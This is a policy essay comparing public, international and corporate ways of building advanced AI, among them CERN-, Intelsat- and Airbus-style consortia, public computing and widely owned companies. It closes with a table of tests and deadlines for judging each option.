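### What to settle in advance

A better comparison would cover one stage at a time. The gap between ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users and Apertus's few, for instance, reflects both the quality of the models and the work of selling them. The builders should also have similar resources at a similar time. Meta's Llama 3.3 and the first Apertus model come close to meeting this condition, but Meta had more experience and looser rules about data. Researchers can't remove every such difference, so they should state which ones remain and whom they favour.

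It is harder to establish what would have happened under a different institution. *Airbus for AI* (Tan, Jackson and colleagues, 2025) cites Sam Altman's 2021 statement that OpenAI looked for public funding before it turned to investors and found no interest. OpenAI is now one of the leading AI companies, but its success can't show whether it would have succeeded or failed as a public laboratory if a government had agreed to fund it.

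A fair comparison has to subtract harms from benefits and show who receives the benefits. Suppose a company's model brings $60 billion to shareholders and $40 billion to customers but does $30 billion of damage to other people, while a public model brings $60 billion to its users and does $5 billion of damage. The company's model has the larger total net benefit, $70 billion against $55 billion, but for everyone except shareholders it is much worse, at $10 billion against $55 billion. Shareholders' gains count too, since many shareholders are people saving for retirement, but the total alone would not show how differently the two models distribute their benefits.

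The judges should also choose the date of comparison before they see any results, because a critic who can choose it afterwards will usually find one that supports their view. In 1990 Minitel made France look far ahead of the United States in online services, but ten years later it made France look behind.

### A national project

The usual model for a national AI project is the Manhattan Project, which produced the atomic bomb in about three years for roughly $2 billion. The army directed it, but companies such as DuPont built and ran many of the plants. The project had one customer and a clear end point, whereas a general-purpose technology has millions of users and keeps improving. It was also so secret that Vice President Harry Truman learned of it only after President Roosevelt died. Bostrom (2025) uses this example in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* to question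 whether voters would really control a national AI project.

Hiring would be harder than in 1942, when physicists had few better-paid jobs to choose from. In *A critique of the call for public AI*, Lockwood, who works on AI infrastructure, calls the workforce the biggest hurdle for any public builder. Lockwood argues that a government needs competitive pay, a compelling mission and a workplace that supports its best performers, and that it can't simply buy the last two.

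The Genesis Mission, a federal effort to speed up science with AI, is the nearest thing the United States has to a national project. Several agencies are contributing, according to *US outlines its $5 billion Genesis Mission to boost science with AI* (Washenko, 2026). The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that the programme had 297 projects by the end of its first year. But the mission's $5 billion is less than 2 percent of what private investors put into American AI in a single year, and it aims to use AI in science rather than to outdo the companies' models. Its success would therefore be weak evidence about a public rival to OpenAI, though it would be good evidence about public research programmes.

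The costs of the Genesis Mission are also in dispute. Its head, Darío Gil, rejects reports that his office is diverting research funds to it (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). If the reports are right, Genesis would have to do better than the research it displaced, which is a much harder test than producing something useful.

### A "CERN for AI"

European governments founded CERN in 1954 to do physics that none of them could easily afford alone. It has lasted seven decades, and its physicists discovered the Higgs boson in 2012. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, has promised a European AI research council that would pool resources in a similar way. *CERN for AI*, from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that no single European government or company could afford to compete in large AI models.

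The think tank's more detailed plan, *Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), puts the cost at €30–35 billion over the first three years. At least a quarter of the resources would go to basic research on making AI reliable and understandable. This is the strongest part of the plan, because Arrow expected companies to neglect this kind of work.

CERN has not had to race companies to find new particles or keep its results secret, so it is a poor precedent for an AI laboratory that would have to compete and protect its work. Bostrom doubts that an international AI laboratory, with staff from many countries and perhaps diplomatic protections, could prevent the theft of dangerous models. Petropoulos and colleagues accept that they can't copy CERN's research structure, so they use ARPA's and add in-house researchers for work that needs secrecy. ARPA has a better record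 with general-purpose technologies than CERN does, but it spread modest sums over many groups, whereas training a leading AI model means spending a great deal of money on one attempt.

The plan also needs a better definition of success. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that it would be enough for about a tenth of the research programmes to meet their goals, because a few large successes could pay for everything. That is reasonable for risky research, but it makes failure hard to recognise. If the institution ran 40 programmes, each with a 10 percent chance of success, it would get fewer than four successes about 42 percent of the time by chance alone. Outside judges would therefore have to assess the value of the successes rather than their number.

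Nobody has yet tried a CERN for AI. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* argues that the Commission's initiatives fall far short of the CERN model. One of them, RAISE, is a scheme to help scientists use AI. The Centre for Future Generations thinks it could become the research hub of a CERN for AI if the EU designs it properly. If these smaller schemes disappoint, supporters of the full plan can fairly reply that Europe never tried it.

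### An "Intelsat for AI"

Intelsat is less famous than CERN but a closer match for a commercial technology. In 1960 AT&T told American regulators that it planned a worldwide satellite system. Its satellites would have moved across the sky at medium altitude, so each country would have needed expensive ground stations to track them. Most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe, and AT&T had little commercial reason to serve poor countries. The American government wanted to win those countries over during the Cold War, so it pursued Intelsat instead, as Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes in detail.

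Congress created a private company, COMSAT, in 1962. Telephone and telegraph companies could own half the shares and the public the other half. Two years later the United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and European countries founded Intelsat to own communications satellites. COMSAT managed the system, and other companies built the equipment under competitive contracts. The first satellite went up in 1965, and the system covered every continent by 1969. Each satellite stayed above one point on the equator, so ground stations could be simple.

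The United States began with 60.1 percent of the votes, and the rules guaranteed that it would keep at least 50.5 percent. But for fourteen kinds of important decision, it also needed the support of members with another 12.5 percent. For some of those, the requirement fell to 8.5 percent after 60 days without agreement. Canada, Japan and Australia together held exactly that share, so the Europeans couldn't block such a decision forever. From 1973, a new agreement capped the American share at 40 percent.

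Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, thinks AT&T would probably have linked the richer countries sooner. If so, public direction delayed service to those countries somewhat but made coverage much wider. The case is better evidence than most histories offer, because AT&T had made its plans before the government stepped in. It supports public direction with private builders, but is only weak evidence about a government doing the engineering itself. Intelsat lost ground to regional satellites and undersea cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

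Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) adapts the design to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people. The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, enough for ordinary decisions. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI, would need a two-thirds majority of votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The project would hire one or more companies to build the models, and leaders of every founding country could shut down its data centres.

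Intelsat is weakest as a precedent for this plan's most important requirement, that members stop training frontier models outside the AGI project. The project would need this so that it could slow down when a system looked dangerous without being overtaken. Intelsat could operate alongside competitors, and the Soviet Union set up a small one in 1971. Governments also controlled the rockets in the 1960s, whereas companies own most of the AI chips today. Those companies would have to give up their most valuable business or continue it as contractors.

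Forethought accepts these drawbacks because of an argument about power in its *AGI and World Government* (2026). Whoever builds the first AGI decides whom it obeys. If that AGI speeds up AI research enough to quickly produce something far more capable, its owner could become stronger than every government, and in effect a world government. Companies have never had to design their boards and voting rules to control that much power. It might pass to a chief executive who ignored the board, or at best to the largest shareholders. Democracies have at least tried to govern political power, and several of them together could stop one member from turning authoritarian.

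Forethought concedes that a company is the builder least likely to end up ruling the world, because its own government has far more force and can take it over. Forethought expects such a takeover and fears that it would happen in haste and without allies. But a group of governments that already controls the chip supply would be harder for outsiders to resist than a company or a single country. The plan therefore adds checks inside the project but removes some outside it. Whether that is a good exchange depends mostly on whether the members would really shut down an American data centre if the United States broke the rules. Forethought is tentative about its conclusions and lists bureaucracy, poor decisions and concentrated power among its worries.

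### An "Airbus for AI"

French and German companies formed Airbus in 1970 with government loans, and British and Spanish companies joined later. It did badly at first. In the mid-1970s it went more than a year without a new order, and anyone judging it after seven years would probably have closed it. It first delivered more airliners than Boeing in 2003.

Concorde is a useful comparison with Airbus because it came from much the same industry in the same period, also with public money. Only the British and French state airlines bought Concorde. Airbus's first aircraft was a wide twin-engine jet that was cheap to run, and private airlines eventually chose it. Tan and colleagues sensibly conclude from Airbus that managers should follow customers' needs rather than political favour. They want several middle-sized countries to merge their AI efforts into one company, without permanent national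 quotas, and to plan in advance how to shut it down if it fails. The Taipei Times (2025) carried a similar proposal for a public-private laboratory that would give its basic models away.

The main problem with the Airbus precedent is time. An airliner design sells for decades, so Airbus could enter the market late and still catch up, but a new AI model can be out of date within a year. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Blueprint for Multinational AI Development* (2025) says there is reason for optimism that such countries could pool enough computing to produce frontier models in the next few years, though they will probably need much more investment to keep up. It also reports that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. That figure overstates how much talent is available, because it includes people who left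 for American companies and would have to want to return.

Leicht, in *The Moonshot*, is more sceptical, noting that for years these countries never came near the frontier. He adds that rich companies struggle too. Elon Musk's xAI now rents computing to its competitor Anthropic. If money and private ownership don't guarantee a place at the frontier, a public consortium's failure to reach it would not by itself show that public ownership was the cause.

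Tan and colleagues say that ten people could produce a first version in three months with about $150,000 of computing. That would be a cheap test, but passing it would show little, because Public AI's service for Apertus started with slightly more computing than that. Finding customers is harder. The French company Mistral builds good models, yet its chatbot had less than 4 percent of the market in France in July 2025. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* suggests that governments promise to buy from each other's suppliers, which would provide steady income, as early military orders did for American chip makers. But an AI company that sells only to the governments that own it could look successful for years while building a product that, like Concorde, no other customers buy.

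### Public computing

A government can also provide computers and let other people decide what to build. This is the most modest proposal and has the best precedents, including NACA's wind tunnels. The National Science Foundation opened supercomputer centres for academics in the mid-1980s, and the one at the University of Illinois later produced the Mosaic browser, which nobody had planned. Lockwood points out that companies and contractors build and run much of America's public supercomputing, so the government doesn't need to design chips or compete for every engineer.

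The fit is good but imperfect. A wind tunnel stays useful for decades, while AI chips need replacing after several years, so a single large purchase would soon lose its value. The purpose can also become vague. The *Public AI White Paper* uses "public" to unite everyone who works towards the common good, with states in a leading role. That may help build a coalition, but a test needs a narrower definition, such as computing that a government pays for and allocates.

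Public computing is also the easiest alternative to test properly. Good applicants usually request more computer time than is available. If managers chose by lottery among equally good applications, as the Swiss National Science Foundation already does for some grants, the losers' work would show what the winners would have done without the computers.

### Widely owned companies under government rules

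Bostrom would keep AGI in one or more companies but spread the shares much more widely. People and governments around the world could buy them, perhaps with a limit of 20 percent per country. The host government would set safety rules and could stop a dangerous product, but would promise not to seize the company or impose punitive taxes. Bostrom argues that this could start immediately because it relies on existing company law. He also argues that foreign rivals with a share of the profits would have less reason to race or commit sabotage. A risky step would need approval from both the company and the government, whereas in a national project the government could approve it alone.

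Bostrom also argues that wide shareholding would be fairer to the world than American public ownership. He estimates that ownership of the world's shares has a Gini coefficient of 0.90 to 0.92, on an inequality scale from 0, where everyone has the same, to 1, where one person has everything. If all Americans owned an AGI project equally and nobody else owned any of it, the coefficient would be about 0.96, because Americans are 4.2 percent of the world's population.

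This is a good reply to anyone who calls nationalisation by one country fair to humanity, but it is less useful for judging the model itself. Founders and early investors may own far more of an AI company than rich people own of shares in general, and an international public project would do better than an American one. Votes can also be more concentrated than profits. Bostrom's illustration includes shares with 1,000 votes each. If 1 percent of shares were like this and the rest had one vote each, the holders of that 1 percent would control about 91 percent of the votes. Bostrom would like votes to be widely spread too, but present owners have little reason to agree.

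In an online discussion of *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, one reader objected that the plan would legitimize enormous fortunes for people who had made the world less safe. The reply was that governments could still tax such fortunes more heavily, for example with an extra 10 percent on incomes above $1 trillion, if they stopped well short of confiscation. Sanders's 50 percent tax, paid in stock, would clearly break the promise that Bostrom wants governments to make, but buying a stake at the market price would not.

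The closest precedent is the American defence industry. Private shareholders own companies such as Lockheed Martin, but the government controls their exports, can place staff in their factories and can demand priority for its orders. Much of its influence comes from being their main customer, which it is unlikely to be for AI. Bostrom doesn't choose between one company and several, but a single company with subsidies and protection from antitrust law would closely resemble the old AT&T, which turned down ARPA's network.

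### The same burden of proof for companies

The status quo should be tested too. The historical case for companies rests largely on trial and error, which works when other people can survive the errors. Most car makers of 1909 mainly harmed their investors when they failed. Leaded petrol did far more damage, but even in that case governments were able to remove it.

Some AI researchers fear accidents that nobody could reverse. If they are right, having many independent builders is dangerous. Suppose ten companies each have a 1 percent chance a year of causing such an accident. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is about 9.6 percent. A single project with a 3 percent chance would be riskier than any one of the companies but much safer than all ten together. The example assumes that the companies' risks are independent and, perhaps least realistically, that the single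 project has no rivals. But it shows why a good record with cars or computers isn't enough to show that companies are the best institutions for building AI.

Companies have made promises that outsiders can check. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen of them agreed to define in advance what level of risk would be intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep the risk below that level. The best evidence in companies' favour would be one of them giving up a profitable release for this reason while a competitor went ahead. But the promises are voluntary, and each company sets its own limits and can change them.

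A government AI project wouldn't necessarily be safer than a company's. In 1979 a Soviet military laboratory in Sverdlovsk released anthrax that killed more than 60 people, and officials blamed bad meat until after the Soviet Union collapsed. A secret national AI project could similarly hide its accidents.

The East India Company is one large historical test of giving a company concentrated power, and it went badly. The company took control of Bengal's taxes in 1765 and kept collecting them through a famine that killed millions of people around 1770. Its private army eventually grew larger than Britain's own. Parliament began to regulate the company in 1773 but did not take over its territories until 1858. This supports Forethought's doubts about corporate government and its expectation that states step in, though here the state did so slowly. Direct rule from London didn't end the famines,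 because Indians couldn't vote out either government.

### Tests and deadlines

The dates and results below are matters of judgement. A government could reasonably choose others, provided that it did so before spending the money.

| Builder | When to judge | Would count in its favour | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| National project | Three years after full funding | Outside scientists get important results that commercial models could not give them | Key staff leave for companies, or the project displaced better research |
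| CERN for AI | Seven years after opening | AI companies adopt its methods for making models reliable | Few people outside the project use its work |
| Intelsat for AI | Two years to sign, then five to operate | Members stop rival training, and the United States accepts a major decision it opposed | A founder trains a frontier model elsewhere, or ignores a vote |
| Airbus for AI | Three years for a product, ten for a business | Most revenue comes from customers who are free to buy elsewhere | Only its sponsors buy from it, or they keep missing its shutdown date |
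| Public computing | Two years after opening | Lottery winners produce more work that others use than the losers do | Chips stand idle, or cost more than renting |
| Widely owned companies | Three years after governments adopt the rules | Investors in many countries hold real voting power, and a company obeys an order to stop | Founders keep control, or a government seizes a company |
| Companies as they are | The next three years | A company gives up a profitable release at a limit it set earlier, and outsiders confirm it | Companies loosen their limits when competitors catch up |

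Some of these alternatives would be much riskier to test than others. A government could try a computing lottery for almost nothing and drop it after two years. An Airbus for AI can start with a small team. But nobody can run a small-scale trial of a worldwide AGI monopoly, and by the time a member broke the rules, it might be too late to return to competing companies. Supporters could reduce the risk by testing parts of the plan first, for example by having several governments jointly run one data centre that any of them can switch off.
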